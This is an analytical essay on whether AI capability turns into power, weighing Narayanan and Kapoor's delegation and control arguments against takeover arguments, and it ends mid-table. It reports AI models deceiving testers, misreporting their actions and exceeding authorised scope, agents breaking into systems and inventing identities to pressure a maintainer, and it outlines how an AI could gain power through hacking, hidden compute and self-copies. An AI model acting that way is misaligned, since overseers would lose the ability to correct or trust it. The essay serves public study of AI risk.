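# Does AI capability become power? Rogue AI against humans equipped with AI

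## What the dispute is about

Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence fear that as AI systems grow more capable, they will gain power over people that people cannot take back. They worry most about superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, agree that AI will grow more capable but deny that power comes with capability. In their view, an AI system has money, accounts, machines or authority because people gave it these, and a system that turned against people would face people with AI of their own. Some critics answer that a capable enough system could take power that nobody gave it. Others worry more that people may hand over so much that no AI ever needs to take anything.

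### The book and the essay

Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University, where Kapoor began working with him as a doctoral student. Their collaboration grew out of Narayanan's 2019 talk on "AI snake oil". According to TIME, the slides were downloaded tens of thousands of times, and the two set out to write a book on the subject. *AI Snake Oil* appeared in September 2024. Much of it is about products that do not work, such as software meant to predict which defendants will miss their trial.

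In Chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil*, titled "Is Advanced AI an Existential Threat?", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer no. *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, a 2024 post in their newsletter, describes the chapter as a critique of fallacies in popular discussion of that threat. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, the book's position is that readers should worry far more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own. The two still regard artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can, as a "serious long-term possibility", according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who quotes the chapter at length in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* (2024).

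In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform economies over decades while people and organisations stay in control. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed their book and essays for Jotwell in June 2026, finds that chapter 5 of the book only sketches the argument against catastrophe and that the later writing develops it fully, so the essay is the better text to test.

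Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge limits to their argument. They describe what they take to be the median outcome, set out a worldview without answering objections point by point, and leave out military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. That may be so, but it is a large omission in an argument about power.

### Why they stopped talking about intelligence

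The familiar case for alarm about AI is that people dominate chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, so an AI as far above people as people are above chimpanzees would dominate people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure different species on a single scale of intelligence. They also argue that the relevant property is power, not intelligence, and define power as "the ability to modify one's environment".

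They support the switch with human history. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors. Yet prehistoric humans, according to a passage from the book that Lee quotes, were "only slightly more capable at shaping the environment than animals were", while modern humans can alter the planet's climate. The growth in power must therefore have come from knowledge, tools and technology, which already make modern people "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors. AI is another such technology, so better AI should add to what people can do.

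The comparison shows that power can grow enormously while brains stay the same, but it settles less about AI than it seems to. Lee, who is on their side, gives a fuller history, saying that intelligence gave humans power mainly because it allowed them to build larger and more complex societies, in which specialists could make better tools and weapons. On that account, power still begins with intelligence. Also, a stone axe or a steam engine did nothing until a person used it, whereas an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account) can work for a long time without a person operating it. People disagree about whether such a system belongs with the tools or the tool users, and the history of axes and engines cannot decide that.

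Still, the essay's terms are useful even to someone who doesn't accept its conclusion. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to carry it out. Power, in practice, is control over money, machines, institutions or people. A model that can draft a flawless payment order has a capability, and it gains power when someone gives it signing rights over the account. AI systems usually gain power through this kind of delegation, in which people give them access, resources or authority to act on their behalf. The essay defines power loosely enough to include capability, since an ability to modify the environment sounds like a capability. The distinction therefore holds only if one keeps track of where a system's means came from.

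### From capability to power, from power to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared course of events as two causal steps. Rising capability leads to AI systems with more and more power, and that power leads to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the systems.

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how strict they are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader. It covers the risks that arise when humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model,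 whether or not they could regain it.

Anyone who expects AI capability to keep rising and wants to prevent loss of control has to stop capability from becoming power or stop power from causing harm. People who fear superintelligence doubt that the first is possible. They expect a sufficiently capable system to acquire power whatever its makers prefer, so they put their hope in alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. An aligned system could be very powerful and still do no harm. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

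Narayanan and Kapoor call their own view "precisely the opposite". They would keep capable systems from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe, and they expect much less from alignment. To defend against a misaligned system, they rely mainly on measures outside it, namely hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity. They rate catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might find out. They went further in September 2025, when they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology, and wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

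The position is at least coherent, because control doesn't strictly require alignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), who are on the other side of the debate, write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people might also control an unaligned one if their safety measures are good enough. Control of an unaligned system, however, depends entirely on those measures, which have to keep working as the system improves.

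### Why a plateau would not settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their essay that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they predict that AI will affect society slowly even if capabilities advance quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and some of them warmed to the essay as a result, Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled. They wrote in the guide that these new sympathisers had possibly misunderstood their thesis, and that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either.

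Narayanan and Kapoor do expect AI to gain no meaningful advantage over trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interest. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. In the main text they say the thesis would hold even then, but the footnote seems more careful.

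AI systems have changed a good deal since April 2025, when the essay could point to agents too unreliable for errands such as booking travel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) lists agents with high levels of autonomy in hacking among the new findings. It names Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a system with frontier-level skill in cyberattack, and calls for continuous monitoring in case such systems come to power fully autonomous cyber agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models can now also tell some tests apart from real use, which makes it harder to trust good behaviour in a test.

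The 2026 report concluded in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of traits that could lead to it, such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. That phrase describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. None of the studies did well on whether their findings would carry over from the laboratory to real use, and the newest systems they covered date from mid-2025, so they were a generation behind by October 2026.

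So evidence that an AI system had acquired something nobody meant to give it would bear directly on the argument, while high or low scores on tests of skill do not.

### Two claims and two challenges

"No power without delegation" is a fair summary of the essay, though not a quotation from it. The idea appears, for example, in its discussion of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations do not adopt technology in a way that would let this happen. Before anyone gave a system access to important decisions, "it would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign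 it, so it would never gain access to the world's resources.

Part IV, on policy, states the view more directly. It opposes nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, and objects in the same spirit to several safety measures: entrusting models with safety decisions, giving them more access to sensitive data so that they can judge a user's intent, and building whole organisations out of AI agents under a developer's control. It warns that such choices "potentially enable superintelligence in the sense of power", meaning more autonomy, organisational ability and access to resources. A developer or customer can grant or refuse each of these, so people would have to grant them for superintelligence in this sense to arise.

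The guide similarly says that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The phrase both describes and recommends external limits, but some of the limits that should exist may not.

The delegation claim is that an AI system has power only if people grant it. Chapter 5 of the book contains a separate claim about rogue systems, meaning those that act against the intent of their developers and users and outside their control. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that an AI acting alone will be more capable than people acting with the help of AI. This parity claim needs its own test. If the delegation claim holds everywhere, a rogue AI stays weak and it hardly matters who would win a contest. If the delegation claim fails even in a few important cases, the argument depends entirely on the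 parity claim, which can support it only if people have AI about as good as the rogue system and that AI keeps working for them.

Critics challenge these claims in two ways, which correspond roughly to a distinction in the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and lose control without a conflict. The report noted that researchers had so far focused mostly on the active kind.

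Takeover is the extreme form of active loss of control, in which AI systems seize decisive power over humanity against its will. Gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, is a slow loss of people's influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles in each. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control even if no AI gains it, which helps to explain why gradual disempowerment can happen without a malicious actor.

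A takeover would require both of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims to fail. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if the delegation claim is true, because people would have granted all the power they lost, in a series of decisions that each looked sensible.

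## The claim that AI has only the power people give it

Narayanan and Kapoor base the delegation claim on how organisations take up new technology. A company first tries a system on work where mistakes do little harm. If the system does well, the company lets it do more, and if it does badly, the company switches it off or redesigns it. Meanwhile people keep limits on the system that it did not set and cannot remove by getting cleverer, such as a cap on its spending or a regulator who can revoke its operator's licence. An AI would therefore reach an important position only after building a long record and being repeatedly trusted with more work, and it would still be subject to those limits. Relying on the record should keep bad systems out of important positions, and the limits should reduce the damage when the record misleads.

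The best example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the self-driving car, which it compares with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which produces more data for improving the software. But putting large numbers of unproven cars on the roads would have been unsafe, so each round could be only somewhat bigger than the last, and the process took more than two decades.

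Their evidence from hospitals is less comforting. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in testing relied partly on doctors having already suspected sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why AI spreads slowly where safety is at stake. That may be right, but the tool had passed its tests and hospitals were already using it on patients when the flaw was discovered.

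### Limits outside the system

Most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind are older than AI. Least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives each person or program only the access its task requires, so an agent that orders stationery gets a supplier list and a payment card but no access to the payroll. Before deployment and at intervals afterwards, auditors check how well a system meets its stated goals. Between audits, monitoring alerts a person when the system behaves in ways its operators didn't expect. A circuit breaker halts operations automatically when they cross a set threshold. Financial markets tightened theirs after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that someone can cancel an order or restore a deleted file.

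Liability and regulation act on the people who run the system. A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to install the other limits, and a regulator can require them. Some of this is still a proposal. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and ask policymakers to clarify this, which suggests that the law is not yet clear.

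They do not want to require a person to approve every action. They expect that under such a rule the person would approve actions without really checking them, or that the rule would lose out to a less safe competitor. The same competitive pressure could weaken other kinds of review.

Some of these limits would hold up better than others as AI improves. A card with a $1,000 limit declines a $1,001 purchase however clever the purchaser is, and a monthly cap keeps the purchaser from getting around the limit by splitting a large order into small ones. But a monitor has to recognise trouble and an auditor has to understand the records, so both can fall behind a system that improves faster than they do. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, among other things, having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable but less reliable ones. That could work well when the overseer only has to check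 whether a payment went to an approved supplier, but it looks much harder when the overseer has to judge whether a long, unfamiliar plan is safe.

### A purchasing agent and its spending limit

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its office supplies. The agent reads requests from staff, compares prices at approved suppliers and pays with a company card limited to $1,000 an order and $10,000 a month.

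The developer then releases a version that is ten times more capable, meaning it can handle ten times as many requests and compare ten times as many offers in the same time. The company installs it without changing the card's limit. The agent now finds better bargains, so the same money buys more paper and chairs. That is a small gain in power by the essay's loose definition, but the agent still can't waste more than $10,000 a month.

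After 500 correct orders, a manager raises the limits to $10,000 an order and $100,000 a month. The software has not changed, but it can now commit ten times as much of the company's money, and its mistakes can cost ten times as much. The manager's decision increased the agent's control over money, which the tenfold gain in capability had left unchanged.

So far, this example supports the delegation claim. However, the manager raised the limit because the agent was good at its job, and would not have raised it if the agent had botched 40 of the 500 orders. The agent's capability therefore contributed to its power through a human decision. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because the manager could have refused. But if a company raises the limit every time an agent does well, capability turns into power after only a short delay, and the managers may never feel that they made a large decision.

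The 500 correct orders gave the manager good evidence that the agent wasn't careless with orders of this kind. If the orders were alike and independent of one another, 500 without a mistake supports an error rate below about 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). A careless agent that gets one order in a hundred wrong would have only about a 0.7% chance of completing all 500 correctly.

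But every one of those orders was for $1,000 or less. A $9,000 order may involve a contract, a delivery schedule and a supplier who haggles, and the agent has no record with any of these. Even if the error rate stays the same, each error can now cost ten times as much, so a rate that was tolerable under the old limit may not be under the new one. Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a paper on part of this problem. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, it proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that gets 99% of orders right might make its mistakes at random, or it might fail on the same sort of order every time, and a manager deciding where to raise a limit needs to know which.

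### The paperclip errand and the market

The example of a robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly is meant to show that this process catches dangerous systems early. The robot takes an instruction too literally, and this fault shows up on its first errand, when it has only the power it needs to visit a shop and its owner is there to see the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same lesson from AI that developers train to maximise a single score over a long period. In a well-known example, a program learned to circle one area of a boat race and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing. They expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

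The argument is convincing for systems that misunderstand what people want. But the AI in the original thought experiment works out that power over the world's resources would help it make paperclips. An AI capable of that could presumably also work out that stealing from a shop would get it switched off. It would then run the errand without stealing, and nobody would learn anything about its goal.

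Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep control of AI out of self-interest. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write, though they add that regulation should reinforce the incentive. They cite the records of four self-driving companies. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and regulators, but the outcome is still open. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause success. It probably did, but four companies is a small sample, and much of Cruise's punishment came from a regulator.

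The market has not always punished companies that neglect safety. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Social media companies arguably neglected safety because hardly anyone can prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, whereas a car crash is easy to trace to the car. Customers and courts can punish poor control if they can see the harm and know who caused it, and if it falls on someone with the means to object. If an AI purchasing agent orders 4,000 staplers by mistake, all of these conditions hold, but if it quietly favours one supplier, perhaps none of them do.

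The bloggers and forecasters on the other side doubt that organisations are even this careful. Scott Alexander is a coauthor of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself to superintelligence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, he says that they look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. His main example is the social network X, which in 2025 released an update of its built-in AI, Grok, that he describes as untested. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours producing abuse. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it to answer factual questions.

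Alexander also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which many of the uses counted were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malpractice liability and professional codes give doctors strong reasons not to hand over their decisions.

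They make the stronger argument about doctors. A doctor who consults a chatbot gives it some influence, but the chatbot can't prescribe anything, and the doctor remains answerable for the treatment. The Grok example is harder to dismiss, because a large company appears to have skipped the careful stage and suffered little for it. The stakes were lower than in a hospital, but there is no sign in the episode that the company had a separate, slower procedure for high-stakes uses.

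### Armies and dominant companies

Besides military AI, which their essay leaves out, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a second case in which their usual reassurances may not apply: a company deploying AI might be so big that it could "take down civilization with it" before its carelessness put it out of business. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, destroying data on an enormous scale. They answer that so much power in one company is a bigger problem than the AI accident, so policy should spread power out and help society recover from shocks. That policy is reasonable, but with this answer they concede that the market can punish a careless company too late.

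In both cases the delegation claim can be true and still offer little comfort, because it sets no limit on how much power AI can have. If an army puts an AI system in charge of weapons, the system has power only because people gave it power, but it may have a great deal.

The military exception is real. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to the AI Futures Project, which says it doesn't know the details of how armed forces use AI. The contracts show that a military is buying from the same companies whose models run in offices, but not that any AI system has authority over anything. Outsiders will find it hard to learn what access the military gives these models.

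Several of the limits described above also weaken in a classified setting. Customers will not abandon a product over failures they never hear about, and someone harmed by a secret system will struggle to sue over it. Least privilege, circuit breakers and internal audits could still work, perhaps very well, since armed forces have long experience of deciding who may do what, but the public would have to trust that they did.

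Narayanan and Kapoor's own analogy suggests that the omission matters. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because the harm from an unsafe power station falls mostly on the country that built it, which gives that country a reason to be careful. They note that nuclear weapons led to an arms race and nuclear power did not. By that reasoning, governments would be most tempted to grant AI dangerous powers for military uses, which the essay sets aside.

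### Passing the tests on purpose

The paperclip errand exposes a system that doesn't know how to behave. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system does know, behaves well while people are testing or watching it, and behaves differently once it has enough power. If that can happen, a good record is no longer good evidence that a system will keep behaving well, and the first half of the delegation argument is in doubt.

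The purchasing trial was an excellent test for carelessness, because a careless agent had only about a 0.7% chance of completing 500 orders without a mistake. But it could not help the manager tell an honest, competent agent from a deceptive, competent one. The honest agent would very probably pass, and the deceptive agent would pass too, because a clean record is how it gets the higher limit. If she thought the odds were a hundred to one against deception before the first order, she should still think so after the five hundredth. Running 5,000 orders would not help either, unless the deceptive agent slipped up or decided that it already had enough.

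Narayanan and Kapoor address this objection in their essay and accept that some deceptive behaviour has already appeared in leading models. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should deal with during development and throughout deployment. They argue that tests for deception are already a standard part of safety evaluation for powerful models, and that better AI improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself. Developers can also look inside a model, which nobody can do with a dishonest employee, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the value of this depends on how the system is built and how much people invest in understanding it. They add that if a deceptive system gets through, limits outside the system still constrain it.

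The last reason is the strongest, because a spending cap limits an agent whether it is honest or deceptive. But it works only while people keep it in place. The purpose of the trial was to decide when to raise the cap, and a deceptive agent does best by waiting until people do.

Models can also get better at telling a test from real use during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model's evaluation awareness (its recognition that it was being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

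A rise of that size within one training run weakens any safety argument that relies on tests. It is weaker evidence of deception, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. The researchers were also able to measure the change, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of deception as something engineers can study. But they may not be able to measure it in future. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their September 2026 essay that many people in AI safety expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make awareness of a test much harder to detect.

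### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

A year after that research, OpenAI decided not to release a model that had done badly in its internal tests. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, as a system that could handle more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not meet the company's standard. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations, and calls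 the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

This is a very good example of the tests before trust that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. OpenAI responded to a more capable model by giving it less access to the world than planned, even though it had set a launch date and competitors were close behind. The tests found deception, and the company treated it much like any other engineering defect. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and train it with rewards for the correct behaviour.

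The example has limits. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the release decision itself, so a company with a lower standard could have released the same model. The tests caught a model that misreported its actions in ways testers could check, but they cannot show how often a model misleads testers without being detected.

The reason the model overstepped also matters for the market argument. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Jain told the Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up, but an agent that has learned to persist may also try to get around a missing permission. So the market may reward some of the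 behaviour that Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to punish.

Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models that it releases to users. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the benefits and risks of AI arise when it is deployed, "not when it is developed". But several of the AI agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026 did so during companies' own tests and training, before any decision about release. A release test keeps a bad model away from customers, but it doesn't limit what the model can access during development.

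OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company says the new model follows users' directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets. That is welcome, but following directions about a spreadsheet is a much easier test than staying within one's authority. The same article reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of limit, since it works whether or not anyone has fixed the model's behaviour.

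### Control without alignment

Alexander accepts that external control is important to safety. In AI 2027, mediocre control helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But he thinks control suits the early stages, when AI is close to human level, and he expects AI to move well past them. Relying on control alone would then be like relying on a good password against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He borrows the comparison from the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that ordinary precautions work against ordinary criminals but are useless against Mossad.

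The joke rests on an argument about what computer security takes for granted. Its practitioners usually know which parts of a system are on their side, since a spam filter doesn't secretly work against its owner. They also assume that attackers will spend less than a state would, and that no hacker will overthrow the legal order that protects the victim. Alexander says that a hostile superintelligence would break all three assumptions. Intelligence agencies do face such opponents, and they care a great deal about alignment, in the sense of making sure that their own agents aren't secretly working for the enemy. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, he writes, but it still has to worry that an employee might be a Russian spy.

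The comparison with Mossad assumes part of what is in dispute. Mossad is dangerous because it has a budget, trained staff and the backing of a state, all of which people gave it. A very capable AI without any of these would not yet be in Mossad's position, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep it from getting them. Alexander would answer that a superintelligence could acquire them for itself, but that claim needs a separate argument about how it would do so.

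The comparison with the Russian spy is more troubling for them. A spy inside an agency can do damage using only the pass, desk and security clearance that the agency knowingly gave him. An AI agent with delegated access could be in the same position even if the delegation claim were true without exception. Still, intelligence agencies don't rely on vetting alone. They also restrict each officer to the secrets that his work requires, a practice known in computer security as least privilege. The comparison therefore supports having both alignment and control.

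Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought his response mostly talked past them. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they instead explained why they spend so little time on recursive self-improvement, which Alexander regards as the main disagreement. Many of the limits on an AI's power are external, they said, so an AI that redesigned itself would still face bottlenecks in building and deploying powerful systems. Alexander argues that a sufficiently capable AI would find ways to get those limits changed, for example by influencing the officials in its way.

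A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor were less relaxed about control without alignment, which their guide had made sound fairly easy. In their September 2026 essay, written after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they wrote that AI control "is not a solved problem". They still think alignment alone is not enough, and they remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, but only if people invest in it. They call for research on controlling more capable agents, work to turn known methods into usable tools, and changes within companies so that people use those tools.

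They also say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately. This supports their case that control is possible, but it is a problem for the delegation argument, which assumes that organisations limit a system before they trust it with anything important. OpenAI did not do this adequately, even though the limits were available and it had more expertise than almost any other company that will ever deploy an AI agent.

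## How an AI could gain power nobody gave it

People who fear a takeover think that even much better limits than OpenAI's would delay the danger without removing it. They expect a capable enough AI with the wrong goal to seek money, computers and influence that nobody meant to give it, and to get them even from careful people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the problem for two decades, makes the starkest version of this case. In *The Problem*, an introduction for newcomers, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

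### Why different goals lead to the same means

The argument assumes an AI that makes long plans and sticks to them, but not one that hates people or fears death. Suppose the purchasing agent's goal is to keep the company's costs as low as possible over the next ten years. A larger budget would help, because the agent could then buy in bulk. Staying switched on would help too, because it can't save money while it's off. If the managers wanted to retrain it to favour local suppliers, it would have a reason to avoid that as well, because the retraining would interfere with its present goal. The reasoning is nearly the same if the goal is to make paperclips or cure malaria.

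MIRI compares an AI that seeks power to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it dislikes them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) explains that the result would be worse than an ordinary accident because the AI would be working against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread.

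Carlsmith applies the argument only to AI that plans and understands how power works, and he treats the time span of a system's goals as one factor in how dangerous it is. A purchasing agent that plans only as far as delivering today's order has little use for a bigger budget next year, and loses nothing if someone switches it off afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that extra resources or continued operation could help a system reach its goal, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention.

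MIRI replies that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Customers want agents that don't give up, which supports this part of the argument. But this demand is evidence only that agents will be persistent, and persistence is much less worrying in a task that ends on Friday than in a goal with no end.

A capable AI might also get what it needs by honest trade. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that this does not protect the weaker party once the stronger one would gain more by overpowering it, and points out that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

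### Why proponents expect the AI to win

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two hundred years' worth of thinking each week. MIRI expects them to beat the rest of humanity through better technology, as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

MIRI accepts that thinking faster doesn't speed up everything else, and says that a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone do the shopping a hundred times faster. But it thinks that good planners need fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do, and that a superintelligence would favour very small machines or engineered microbes because experiments with them run faster. These claims are about technology that doesn't exist, and Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute MIRI's view of how much testing a new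 technology needs.

MIRI also argues that an AI could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, provided that a failed attempt doesn't prevent the others. Carlsmith gives the example of a lab that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, which would end any remaining attempts. He adds that a strategically sophisticated system would be less likely to make attempts that will probably fail. Such a system would be harder to catch, but it would also try less often.

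### Breaking in, paying and persuading

Carlsmith describes ways an AI might gain power, partly to show that seeking power differs from getting it. Nearly all of these methods work better in secret, so the AI would first have to avoid notice.

To break into a computer system, an AI needs a connection to it, a weakness to exploit, and time before anyone reacts. A break-in could give it computing power, money, information or control of automated equipment. Carlsmith observes that an AI's hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time, and defenders will have AI too. Agents got into real systems during tests in 2026. What an AI gains from a break-in depends on what the computers control. An intruder in a fully automated factory's network could run the factory, but where people operate the machines, it would get files and perhaps a way to stop production. An AI that can hack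 could therefore gain more in a more automated economy.

An AI with money could get things without breaking anything. It could make money by stealing, investing, selling goods and services, or winning influence over rich people. How much it made would depend on its starting position and its competitors. It would also need somewhere to keep the money, but banks check their customers' identities and freeze accounts that look suspicious.

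An AI with a small budget could rent computers to run AI models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting a machine that can run a small but capable model at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year. The purchasing agent with its $10,000 monthly limit could in principle keep between six and thirteen such machines running. It would then have power that nobody meant to give it when they approved its budget. It would lose that power as soon as a manager questioned the rental charges. Larger projects cost more and are harder to hide. A factory for advanced chips, for example, costs billions of dollars.

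An AI without a body would also need people, at least until robots can do their work. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways to get them to work for it, and adds that an AI could gain wider influence by lobbying or by manipulating political debate. The people it approaches can refuse, report it, or take the money and do nothing.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber evaluation in which agents had internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026), one agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by inventing online identities and using them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The failed attempt is weak evidence that AI can manipulate people,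 but it shows that a model can come up with this method without a takeover plan or any instruction to deceive that particular person. An agent could also approach many maintainers, and not all of them will be so careful. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access and begun to monitor its evaluations in real time.

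### Copies on other computers

Switching off an AI works only if people know about and control every computer it runs on, because a copy elsewhere could keep running. To make such a copy, the AI would need its own weights (the very large file of numbers that training produces), a computer powerful enough to run them, and software to connect the two. Carlsmith thinks a system with copies on an unknown number of computers around the world might be very difficult to eradicate.

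AISI has tested some of the skills a model would need to replicate itself, and Air and colleagues report that success in these evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A model that passes these controlled tests could still fail on the open internet, where it would face real defences and have to find and pay for its own computers. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade, published a harder test in May 2026. They told an agent to break into another machine, install a working copy of a model there, and get the copy to answer questions. Earlier studies had either given the agent access to the second machine or tested hacking and copying separately. The results for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, leaving out runs in which the model refused, were these:

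| Model | Released | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
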